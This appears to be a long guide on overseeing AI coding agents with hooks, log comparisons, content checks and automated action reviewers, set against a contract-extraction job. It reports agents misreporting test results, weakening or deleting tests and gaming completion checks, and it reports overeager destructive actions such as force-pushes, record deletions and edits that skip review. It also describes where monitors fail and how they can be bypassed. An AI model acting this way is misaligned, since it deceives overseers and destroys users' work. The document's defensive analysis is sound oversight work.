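For the comparison to be accurate, the protective hook has to write its own log entries. A separate logging hook runs independently, so its log can be complete even if the protective hook failed. The comparison should cover every tool that can change files, not just those in the matcher, or it will have the same gaps as the hook. It also has to include subagents' tool calls, because hooks in the settings files run for those too.

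The log should be outside any folder that the agent can write to. The script should write the entry without using jq, because if jq is missing, the protection is disabled and the script might also fail to log the problem.

The comparison should run during the session, so that the supervisor learns of a fault before the damage spreads. A hook that isn't running can't report the fault, so the comparison needs a separate program, which the computer's scheduler starts every few minutes. At 45 seconds per contract, an agent that writes each record with its editing tool should produce about six or seven log entries in five minutes. If the transcript shows new edits during that time but the log has no new entries, the program notifies the supervisor or stops the session. If neither file has grown, the agent may be reading a long document.

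Claude Code writes the transcript with a slight delay, so the program should leave out the most recent minute. Running the comparison in a hook at the end of the session is also unwise, because all such hooks share a default limit of 1.5 seconds, which may be too short for a long transcript. Anthropic's changelog also lists a fault, since fixed, that cut these hooks off after 1.5 seconds even when the user had set a longer limit.

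### What 100 clean trials can establish

Suppose a hook passes 100 tests in a row. If it fails on each call with probability p, independently of the other calls, the chance of 100 successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that still leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean run is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

A perfect record over 100 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. This follows from the rule of three, which says that the upper limit is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

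A hook that failed 3% of the time would miss about 12 of the 400 contract records. That is tolerable if the hook checks the number of fields, because the supervisor can rerun the check on the finished files, but even one miss may be too many if the hook protects a live database. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is practical only with an automated test.

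Even then, the limit applies only while conditions stay the same. In issue 25655, the hooks ran 347 times before compaction, after which the failure rate rose to 100%. If there were no failures before compaction, the rule of three would have given a failure rate below 0.9% at that point.

Many of the reported faults depend on the environment in this way. An unquoted path stops the hook only if it contains a space, and then it does so every time, so thousands of successful trials in a folder called "contracts" would not expose the fault in a folder called "Supplier Contracts". The byte-order mark affected Windows, where paths can also contain backslashes, so Anthropic's protective script has a line that converts them. Without that line, a file in the ".git" folder would not match the pattern ".git/" on Windows, and tests on a Mac would never show that the line was missing.

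The supervisor will usually learn more from testing ten different conditions once each than from testing one condition 100 times. Useful conditions to test include the computer or cloud service that will run the real job, a path with a space, a compacted session, a subagent, and several tool calls at once. Repeating a test is worthwhile for faults that appear only some of the time under the same conditions, like the lost answers in Cursor.

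## Checks that pass while the work is wrong

A hook can run on all 400 contract records, leave a complete log and still let bad work through, because it tests a property that is easy to check instead of the one that matters. The hook that counts fields will accept a record with 50 wrong values. Software tests and format checks have the same weakness. Test edits and log comparisons will not expose the problem, because the checks are working as designed.

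### 543 tests passed and none failed

Christopher Meiklejohn (2026), in *Babysitting the Agent*, gives a detailed account of this problem. He builds Zabriskie, a social app for live music, mostly with Claude. Over two weeks in spring 2026 he added 52 safeguards, each in response to a specific failure. He lists these among them:

| What the agent had done | What Meiklejohn added |
|---|---|
| Claimed that the tests had passed, when the only recent run came from a different branch | A hook that refuses to upload code unless the browser tests ran after the latest commit |
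| Submitted a change that passed its tests against an old version of the project, then failed in the current one | A hook that refuses to upload a branch that is behind the main version |
| Kept editing branches that he had already merged, so its changes never reached the site | A hook that blocks edits on merged branches, which he wrote four separate times |
| Used fixed colours that broke the app's dark mode | A scan that blocks commits containing such colours |
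| Removed "duplicate" concerts from the database, destroying attendance records for bands that played twice in one day | A check on database changes before each commit |

Some of these are git hooks, which run when someone commits or uploads code. Meiklejohn also required a screenshot of each change working, but the agent found ways around that. He reports that each hook works for the failure it was written for, but the agent then fails in some other way. He does not report how often each hook has blocked something.

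After the agent redesigned the app's festival pages, the server code compiled, 543 tests passed and none failed, and the screenshots looked fine, so Meiklejohn merged the change. When he opened the live site, the banner was a solid black rectangle because of an invalid colour code. The cards on the index page did not respond to clicks because the component that the agent reused for them had silently dropped their click action. Half the page did not match the design, and the layout had two stacked boxes where the design had one.

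Over the next hour he sent five messages describing the faults, each after the agent had reported the previous fix as complete. Fixing the redesign took five more pull requests. Evidently none of the 543 tests had checked that clicking a card on the new page opened anything.

*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a similar gap that had already taken the whole app offline in April. A test passed because it found what it was checking for while the page was still loading. The page crashed once it had loaded, and users got a blank screen. Meiklejohn then made the browser tests fail on any uncaught error in the page. This is better than checking for the specific mistake because it also catches other mistakes with the same effect.

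Meiklejohn also keeps a database of the agent's notable failures, with 22 from the first of the two weeks and 34 from the second. In 11 of the first week's failures and 16 of the second's, the agent had claimed that something worked and a user found that it did not. He concludes that the proportion stayed at about half however many safeguards he added.

This is one developer's experience with one app, and he classified the failures himself. He doesn't say how much work the agent did each week, so the rise from 22 to 34 may only mean that the agent did more work. There might have been more failures of every kind without the hooks, so the steady share of one half doesn't show that they were useless. The festival pages are stronger evidence than the counts, because the faults were obvious to anyone who opened the site.

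### Tests that the agent wrote itself

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often checked test results instead of reading code. One always told the agent to run the tests and show the results, because results are quicker to review. Several added that this works only if the tests are good. One thought people could stop reading the source code, but only if a person took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured everything the designer wanted.

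Tests that the agent wrote can pass when its code is wrong, because the tests and the code share any misreading of the request. If the agent thinks "notice period" means the renewal period, it will write code that extracts the renewal period and a test that expects it. In the experiments in *TDD-Agent* (2026), most failed tasks ended with code that passed the agent's own tests but failed tests the agent had not written.

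*FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build software features in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing, 45.2% still passed the hidden tests. A supervisor who saw only that the agent's tests had passed would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the work would pass the hidden tests.

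The results were worse after a failed stage. Of the 713 later stages that still ended with the agent's tests passing, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests, probably in part because the agent was building on faulty code. A supervisor who knows of a fault at one milestone has reason to distrust the agent's tests at the next.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), researchers had four models write test suites from a specification alone. They ran each suite on a correct program written by people and on wrong programs for the same request:

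| Model that wrote the tests | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

If half of all programs were wrong, a program that passed GLM-5.2's tests would have about a 72% chance of being correct. One that passed Fable 5's tests would have about a 39% chance, because those tests accepted wrong programs more often than the correct one. But the second column is based on only 7 to 20 code repositories per model, and the wrong programs came from repositories where the model itself had gone wrong. The correct programs were written by people, and a model's tests may suit its own way of writing code. The table is better evidence that such tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones than it is of how the models rank.

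Some tests pass even when the code they check is broken. *SWE Atlas* (2026) replaced working code with broken versions to see whether agents' tests would fail. In one task, it replaced a function that processes email with a single line that returns 0. GPT-5.4's test still passed because it used a mailbox in which every message had already been read, so the correct function would also have returned 0 and changed nothing. A test with unread messages would have failed, because the broken function didn't mark them as read.

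Tests written by people have flaws too. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classified the assertions in tests, the lines that state the expected result. Agents wrote weak assertions in 14.63% of cases, more often than people did, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had expected. A strong agent with a precise specification can write correct code despite incomplete tests. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), the agent's final programs passed every hidden test suite. But when the researchers planted a fault that tied certain data to a login session instead of to the user, the agent's own tests all still passed, while a separate verifier found the fault.

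### When maintainers judged patches that had passed

Tests written by people can also let unsuitable work through. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares automated tests with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project. METR, which evaluates AI systems, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects in which an agent's fix counts as working if it passes the tests.

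Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 agent patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They were not told whether a person or an agent had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, which means a rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent patches that had passed the tests.

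Not all of those patches contained errors. The maintainers rejected some for poor style, some because they broke other code, and some because they did not solve the problem. The agents also had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human developer usually would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better. The study still shows that a patch can pass the tests without being usable by the project.

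Maintainers can also accept fixes that don't deliver the intended improvement. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 30 merged fixes that agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three improved speed or memory use by less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. The researchers chose fixes that changed a test and were practical to run, so these proportions may not hold for merged fixes in general.

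In 17 of the 28 cases where the comparison was possible, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code. Tests of ordinary behaviour should pass both before and after a speed-up, so passing them is no evidence that the code got faster. One agent did add a speed test, but it allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took the old code about 41 microseconds. The operation could become more than 2,000 times slower before the test failed.

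Qi and colleagues also generated their own tests and found that 14 of the 30 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways the agent had not mentioned. One fix made a search faster, but the search could no longer find an entry if the entries had been added in descending order. None of the agent's tests added entries in that order.

A supervisor can make the same comparison with little effort by running a new test on the code from before the change. A test meant to show that the change works should fail there. If it passes, it has not tested the change.

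### Hooks that decide when the agent may finish

A completion hook, such as the Stop hook that waits for 400 entries, can use a script, a model or a helper agent to judge whether the coding agent may finish. In one of Anthropic's two examples, a model decides whether all the requested tasks are complete, using only the data that the hook passes to it. In the other, a helper agent runs the unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, and stops the coding agent from finishing if any fail. The helper can open files and run commands, but Anthropic describes this type of hook as experimental.

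Such a hook prevents the agent from stopping halfway, but it also makes meeting that condition the agent's goal. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to build a software library, a collection of code for other programs to use. When the agents could run the tests as they worked, they put the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. Hiding the tests did not solve the problem, because the agents then built too little of the library.

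An agent can also pass a check by changing the tests. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent repairing a test that required a value to equal exactly 5 loosened that requirement. In another set of tests, after failing several times to repair one test, it removed that test and reported a 100% pass rate for the rest. A hook that requires all tests to pass would have let the agent finish in both cases. The study recommends that a person approve any change to what a test expects or to which tests run. A hook can help by checking whether the number of tests has changed since the start, and the supervisor can make the test files read-only.

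A hook that demands 400 complete contract records could lead the agent to invent values for illegible scans. If the hook also accepts a stated reason in place of a record, the agent could label difficult contracts unreadable, so the limit of ten per batch is still needed. When a model judges the hook's condition, it can also mark it as impossible to meet, and Claude Code then lets the agent stop.

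If the agent ends a response by asking which of two amendments applies, a simple Stop hook will send it back to work without an answer, and the agent may guess. The hook's script should let the agent stop when it has a question for the supervisor.

### False alarms and why people switch checks off

A check can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests attached to a pull request can be too strict, because they were written for one particular change and not for every valid solution. Some of the work counted as failures in studies with hidden tests may therefore be correct.

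*VerifierBench* (2026) found agent-written checks that imposed conditions the task had never set. One treated a missing optional setting as empty, although the documentation gave it a default value. The agent had tested its check, but every valid example it tried included the setting, so the fault never appeared.

When errors are rare, even a hook with a low false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose four of the 400 records are wrong, and a hook catches three of them but also flags 5% of the 396 good ones. It raises about 23 alarms, of which 20 are false. If they come in random order, there is a 46% chance that the first five are all false. After five false alarms in a row, many supervisors would stop investigating or switch the hook off, and would then miss the three real errors. With a false alarm rate of 1%, there would be about seven alarms, three of them real.

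A check can also block work that someone urgently needs. Before the April outage, Meiklejohn had set up a gate that required every change to include a form stating its scope and risk and pointing to passing tests. In one version, each attempt to upload code regenerated a file, and the gate then refused the upload because that file had changed, so nobody could upload anything. During the outage, restoring the old version in the normal way would have meant waiting for the same gate and tests, so he bypassed them and restored it directly at the hosting service. This was sensible in an emergency, but people who bypass a gate also learn how to bypass it later.

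It is safer for hooks to block only actions that are almost never justified, such as editing an original PDF. Less certain findings can go on a list for the next scheduled review. Restoring a saved state that a person has already accepted should not require passing the checks for new work. An organisation can also put its essential hooks in centrally managed settings. According to Anthropic, these hooks keep running even if a user disables all hooks in their own settings.

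### 400 well-formed files and a missing column

Suppose one of the 50 fields in each contract record holds a price table with columns for item code, unit price, yearly cost and discount. In 60 of the PDFs, the table is so wide that the discount column continues on the next page, and the agent's conversion script drops that column. When the agent finishes, a hook confirms that there are 400 files and that each is valid JSON with 50 fields. Every file passes, and the department later pays full price to 60 suppliers.

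To find this error, a check has to compare the records with the contracts:

| Content check | What it can find | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The record has as many table rows as the contract | Missing items | A missing column, or one row lost and another duplicated |
| The yearly costs add up to the total stated in the contract | A missing or wrong cost | Two costs swapped, or an error in a column outside the total |
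| Every item code in the contract is in the record, and the reverse | Missing or invented items | The right code with another item's price |
| Every column heading in the contract is in the record | The missing discount column | Wrong values under the right heading |
| Every value in the record appears somewhere in the contract | Many invented values | A real value in the wrong field |

Checking the number of rows, the yearly costs and the item codes is natural for a table, but records missing the discount column could pass all three checks if the stated total is the one before discounts. Only comparing the headings finds the missing column.

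The check must also take its information about the contract from the contract itself. If the agent converts each PDF to text and loses the column, comparing the record with that text will show no difference. The supervisor can instead compare the record with the output of a separate conversion program, or with a list of contract numbers that the department already had. Otherwise the check repeats the agent's mistake, as a test does when the agent has misread the request.

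None of these checks establishes that the agent understood the contract. If a contract has a 90-day notice period and a 30-day payment term, a record that gives the notice period as 30 days passes, because "30 days" appears in the text. A record can also match its PDF in every row, total and code but have an outdated price because a later amendment changed it. To find those errors, someone has to read a sample of the contracts. The last check in the table will also raise false alarms, for example when a contract has "ninety days" and the record has 90, so it is better to use it to list possible errors than to block the agent.

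The supervisor can test the checks before relying on them. After the first 20 contracts, they can copy the corrected records and damage each copy in a known way, by deleting a column, swapping two costs or changing a notice period to another number in the same contract. If the checks find 12 of the 20 faults, the eight they miss show which kinds of error a person still has to look for. Running the same checks on the undamaged records gives a first estimate of the false alarm rate. The supervisor should keep at least one content check where the agent can't read it, and run it only at the scheduled reviews, so the agent can't tailor its records to pass.

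## Using a second model to approve or block actions

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user asked for. If the contract agent tries to delete its output folder, that is fine when the supervisor has just told it to discard the first 20 records and start again, but without such an instruction the deletion may destroy hours of work. A fixed hook that matches the delete command would allow both deletions or block both. An automated reviewer reads the user's messages as well as the command, so it can allow a deletion the supervisor requested and block one the agent chose on its own.

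A supervisor who uses a second model instead of a hook gives up some predictability. The supervisor can read a hook's script to work out what it will block, but a model can misread a request, and only testing shows how often it does.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's automated reviewer runs in a setting called auto mode. Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional research preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. At the time, the company's engineering blog described a design that sorts actions into three tiers.

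Actions that only read, such as opening a file or searching a folder, go ahead without review. Actions that match a narrow allow rule, such as one for the project's test command, also skip review. Auto mode suspends rules that permit nearly anything, such as one allowing every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete.

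Edits to files inside the project folder, the middle tier, also go ahead without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.

Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and subagent launches. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, first gives a one-word answer. An action runs if the filter passes it. If the filter flags it, the same model receives the same input again, with instructions to reason carefully before deciding.

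The reviewer works from more than 20 default rules covering destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. It then considers exceptions and what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose to do by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to a colleague.

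### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, because the agent could argue that an action is safe or that the user has implicitly approved it. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain hostile text from a file or web page.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. The reviewer performed worse on overeager actions when it also received the explanations and results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly requested.

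With the results removed, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a job's number in a list or made it up, unless the user named that job. The reviewer also can't tell what a script will do from the command that runs it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. The command's instructions are in a separate file, so it deletes only the build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

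Anthropic's reviewer can examine a script that the agent wrote during the session, such as the contract agent's import script, because the tool call that created the file contains its text. If the agent runs a script that a colleague wrote last year, the reviewer probably has only the script's name, even if the agent has read the file.

According to Anthropic, current versions of Claude Code also give the reviewer the project's CLAUDE.md file and, before a command that would discard uncommitted changes, information on whether there are any.

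### When the reviewer blocks an action

A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to permission prompts. Auto mode resumes if the supervisor approves the action.

Handing control back to a person only helps if someone is there. If the contract agent reaches the limit at midnight, the session waits until morning. A run started from a script may have nowhere to show a prompt. In March, such a run ended when it reached the limit. In current versions, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working, so a supervisor may wrongly expect repeated blocks to stop the job.

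Auto mode fails closed, unlike most hooks. If the reviewer returns no verdict, for example because its output is unreadable, Claude Code denies the action. Ordinary blocks produce a notification and appear in a list of recently blocked actions, but according to Anthropic, some denials without a verdict produce no notification and aren't listed. The supervisor may then notice only that a step is missing or that the agent has done it another way.

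### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees. The reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5%, so the second check removed about 95% of the false alarms.

The company also collected 52 real overeager actions, and the reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic used these cases to tune the fast filter, so the miss rate may be higher on new ones.

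Suppose 10 of 10,000 tool calls are dangerous. At the published rates, the reviewer would handle them roughly as follows:

| | 10 dangerous calls | 9,990 harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter flags | 9 | 849 |
| Second look still blocks | 8 | 40 |
| Go ahead | 2 | 9,950 |

The reviewer would catch about eight dangerous calls, miss two and raise 40 false alarms. Only one block in six would be justified, so a supervisor who reads the list of blocked actions would find most of them harmless. A false alarm usually causes little disruption, since the agent tries another approach.

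For the same reason, the number of blocks doesn't show how well the reviewer works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about one in ten sessions would contain a false alarm if each had only 26 harmless calls. The blocks at Gusto could therefore be mostly false alarms.

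### Seeing the danger but misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes. The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the version history on the server. The user hadn't mentioned force-pushing, but the reviewer treated the request as consent. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one.

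This mistake could easily happen in the contract job. The supervisor might write "finish the import once the records look right", meaning the trial import into the copy of the database. The agent decides the records look right and starts writing to the live database. The reviewer identifies a risky change to a production system, but it also finds the supervisor's message about finishing the import.

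Anthropic tried to solve this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. Its current documentation says that, to give consent, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the name of the branch. Consent also normally covers only one action. Anthropic gives no miss rate for the reviewer under these conditions, so it is unclear how much they have reduced the problem.

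Supervisors can also state what the agent must not do. If they write "wait until I review before importing", the reviewer should block the import until they lift the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the review has happened. The reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so it can no longer enforce the restriction if context compaction removes that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for restrictions that must hold.

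### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It relies more on the sandbox than auto mode does. Codex runs any action the sandbox permits, and the reviewer examines only requests to go beyond it, such as using the network or editing files elsewhere on the computer.

In the company's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 it examined. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

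OpenAI also gives its reviewer different information than Anthropic does. According to *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls, and it can open files to gather missing facts, though it rarely does. It could therefore check who owns a job before the agent cancels it. But it could also accept a mistaken explanation from the agent, which is the risk Anthropic wanted to avoid.

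Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, covering unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is only a rough measure of false alarms, because users sometimes approve requests they shouldn't.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
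|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reading, most edits in the project folder, narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox already permits |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, tool calls, CLAUDE.md | User's messages, agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| What happens at the limit | Permission prompts return | Codex stops the current turn |
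| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real ones | 90.3% of synthetic ones |
| Harmless or approved actions blocked | 0.4% | 0.9% |

These results don't show that Auto-review is the better reviewer. Synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. Anthropic's reviewer missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, a third of its miss rate on the real overeager actions, although the two sets also contained different kinds of action. OpenAI's figures also describe an older version of Auto-review, as the company had released a new one by early August.

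Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and they don't expect a system of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. Their testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. They add that an agent hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. For the contracts, such damage would include overwriting good records in the output folder.

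### Harm in flagged sessions

Tests on selected actions don't show whether an automated reviewer reduces harm in everyday work. Anthropic's evidence on that question comes from flagged sessions, where serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%).

A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 or higher counted as serious harm. Anthropic says auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level it tested.

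Users chose their own mode, which weakens the comparison. Both percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged, and Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag. Suppose 63 sessions in each mode contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 sessions in manual mode, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 in auto mode, perhaps because the reviewer's blocks drew attention to them, the rate would be 2.4% for the same amount of harm. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions or of all hours worked.

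One likely bias works against auto mode, because its sessions tend to run longer without interruption and so give the agent more chances to do harm in each one. The manual group probably also includes people with broad allow rules, who see few prompts, so the figures reflect manual approval as people use it more than careful manual approval. They are consistent with auto mode being safer for typical users, but they do not establish it.

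### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently and found a far higher miss rate. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but often left its exact scope or risk vague. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files in isolated test environments.

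The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they could cover and how much was at stake. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent could change. For example, a request might cover job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. The researchers then checked each of the 253 changes the agent attempted.

| | Unauthorised actions | Went ahead | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
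| Actions the reviewer examined | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skipped review | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Total | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The reviewer also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (19.8%). Overall, it made little difference, as the agent safely completed 32.8% of the tasks in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

The gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes mainly from the kinds of action in each test. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that an employee had noticed were wrong, and many were probably conspicuous, such as a force-push. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items with similar names next to each other. The reviewer can't distinguish cancelling the wrong job from cancelling the right one without information about who owns each job. The agent might have looked that up, but auto mode removes the results of such lookups from the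 session before passing it to the reviewer.

The reviewer seemed to respond more to the size of an action than to whether the user had authorised it. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single item and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains part of this difference. When the stakes were higher, the reviewer caught somewhat more unauthorised actions, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

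File edits account for the rest of the gap. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of those files instead. The list was in the project folder, so the edit skipped review. This part of the result depends on the test's design, because in many real systems editing a local list would not delete anything from a server. But some projects control their servers through files in the project folder, where an unreviewed edit can have serious effects once someone deploys it.

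The study used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran each request once, in April 2026. Another model, Claude Opus, judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since then, so the 81% may be out of date. Ji and colleagues also emphasise that the 81% was never an estimate for ordinary work.

However, auto mode exempts most edits in the project folder from review. If the purchasing department keeps its "originals" folder there, the agent could overwrite a contract with its file-writing tool without the reviewer checking it, so the protective hook and read-only access are still necessary.

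### Current defaults and advice for high-stakes work

Anthropic made auto mode the default in stages. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). Users who had already chosen another default could keep that setting.

Version 2.1.283 extended the default to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. It came out after version 2.1.278, which *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, dates to 19 September. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to notify Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

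There are exceptions. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law start in Manual mode, as do runs launched from a script that doesn't specify a mode (as of version 2.1.302). These scripted runs deny any action that needs approval if nothing has been set up to grant it. If the purchasing department tests its job in the terminal and then launches it overnight from a script, the overnight run may lack the reviewer and fail at commands that worked in the test, so the supervisor should set the mode explicitly.

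As of May 2026, a person answered approval requests in Codex by default, and users had to switch Auto-review on (Vaughan, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*, 2026). An August update let users switch it on for a single run by adding an option to the start command (Vaughan, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, 2026).

In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. It still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. They can do this without leaving auto mode, because a rule that forces a permission prompt still works there. The department could require a prompt for the live import and let the reviewer model handle everything else.

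OpenAI says Auto-review should complement, not replace, a well-designed sandbox, monitoring and an organisation's own policies. If too many routine actions need review, it recommends adjusting the sandbox, for example by giving the agent write access to one more folder. This is safer than teaching the reviewer to approve a constant stream of requests.

### Harmless actions can still produce wrong work

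An action reviewer checks whether an action could cause serious harm and whether the user authorised it, not whether the finished code or document is correct. Saving a contract record with the wrong notice period passes both checks, because the user authorised the save and it doesn't cause the kind of serious harm the reviewer looks for.

The reviewer usually can't catch such a mistake. In auto mode, edits in the project folder skip review, so the agent could write all 400 records without the reviewer checking any of them. If the agent wrote them with a shell command, the reviewer would check the command, but it wouldn't have the text of the contracts to check the values against. Auto-review's reviewer can read the results of tool calls, but Codex doesn't consult it about files the agent already has permission to write.

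Even a reviewer with a miss rate of zero would let these errors through. They aren't dangerous actions, so they don't count as misses in any of these tests.

Auto mode may also make some wrong results more likely. Anthropic says it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification. If two amendments give different prices, the agent may choose one and carry on. It still asks if the user's instructions clearly call for it, so the opening message should name the situations in which the agent must stop and ask, such as conflicting amendments or an illegible price.

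## Watching a session and deciding when to step in

Between planned reviews, every hook and automated reviewer can miss a wrong notice period, but a person who opens the record while the agent is still working might notice it. The supervisor can't read everything, so they have to decide what to look at, when to look, and what to do if something seems wrong.

### What a supervisor can see

| What to watch | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
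|---|---|---|
| Action log (tool calls and their results) | The agent skips the amendments or repeats a failing command | Whether the agent understood the text it opened |
| Stated reasoning | A misreading that the agent puts into words | A misreading it never mentions |
| Changed files | Wrong values, or edits outside the output folder | An upload, or any other action that leaves the files unchanged |
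| Time and cost | A stall, a loop, or a pace too fast for reading contracts | Errors made at the normal pace |

The agent's stated reasoning is the least reliable of these. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that roughly 10% of the time, the agent was wrong about why it had done something but still sounded confident. A supervisor should act on a mistake in an explanation, but a sensible explanation doesn't show that the agent did what it describes.

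A long session also produces far too much text to read. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each user message led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. At a typical adult reading speed of 238 words per minute, that output would take ten minutes to read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of agents writing six to nine times faster than people read. If the contract agent wrote without pause for six hours, reading its output would take 38 to 53 hours.

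For the contracts, it is usually more informative to open one new record beside its PDF than to watch the log scroll past.

### How many developers watch

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who rarely watched their agents work. A year later, 57% of the 203 developers who answered Wu and colleagues' survey said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

Task length may explain part of the gap, since the 17 developers mostly gave agents small, simple tasks that left little to watch. The survey respondents may have had longer runs in 2026, but Wu and colleagues do not report run lengths.

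The samples also differ. Cost hardly affected how the 17 participants supervised their agents. The survey's respondents came from 25 countries, about a third were freelance or independent developers, and 39% often hit a usage limit before finishing a task. People with a limited budget have more reason to stop an agent that is wasting it.

The two studies may also have counted different things as watching. The interviewer had an hour to ask each person what they did during a run. In the survey, someone who glanced at the screen twice an hour could honestly choose the same answer as someone who followed every step. Some respondents probably also overstated how closely they watched.

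Session logs show when users step in without relying on their own accounts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. In another 45.7%, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Users therefore objected about ten times as often after the agent had stopped as while it was working. These developers are early adopters, and a language model classified their messages. The logs also can't show whether users were watching, since a person can watch for an hour without finding a reason to interrupt.

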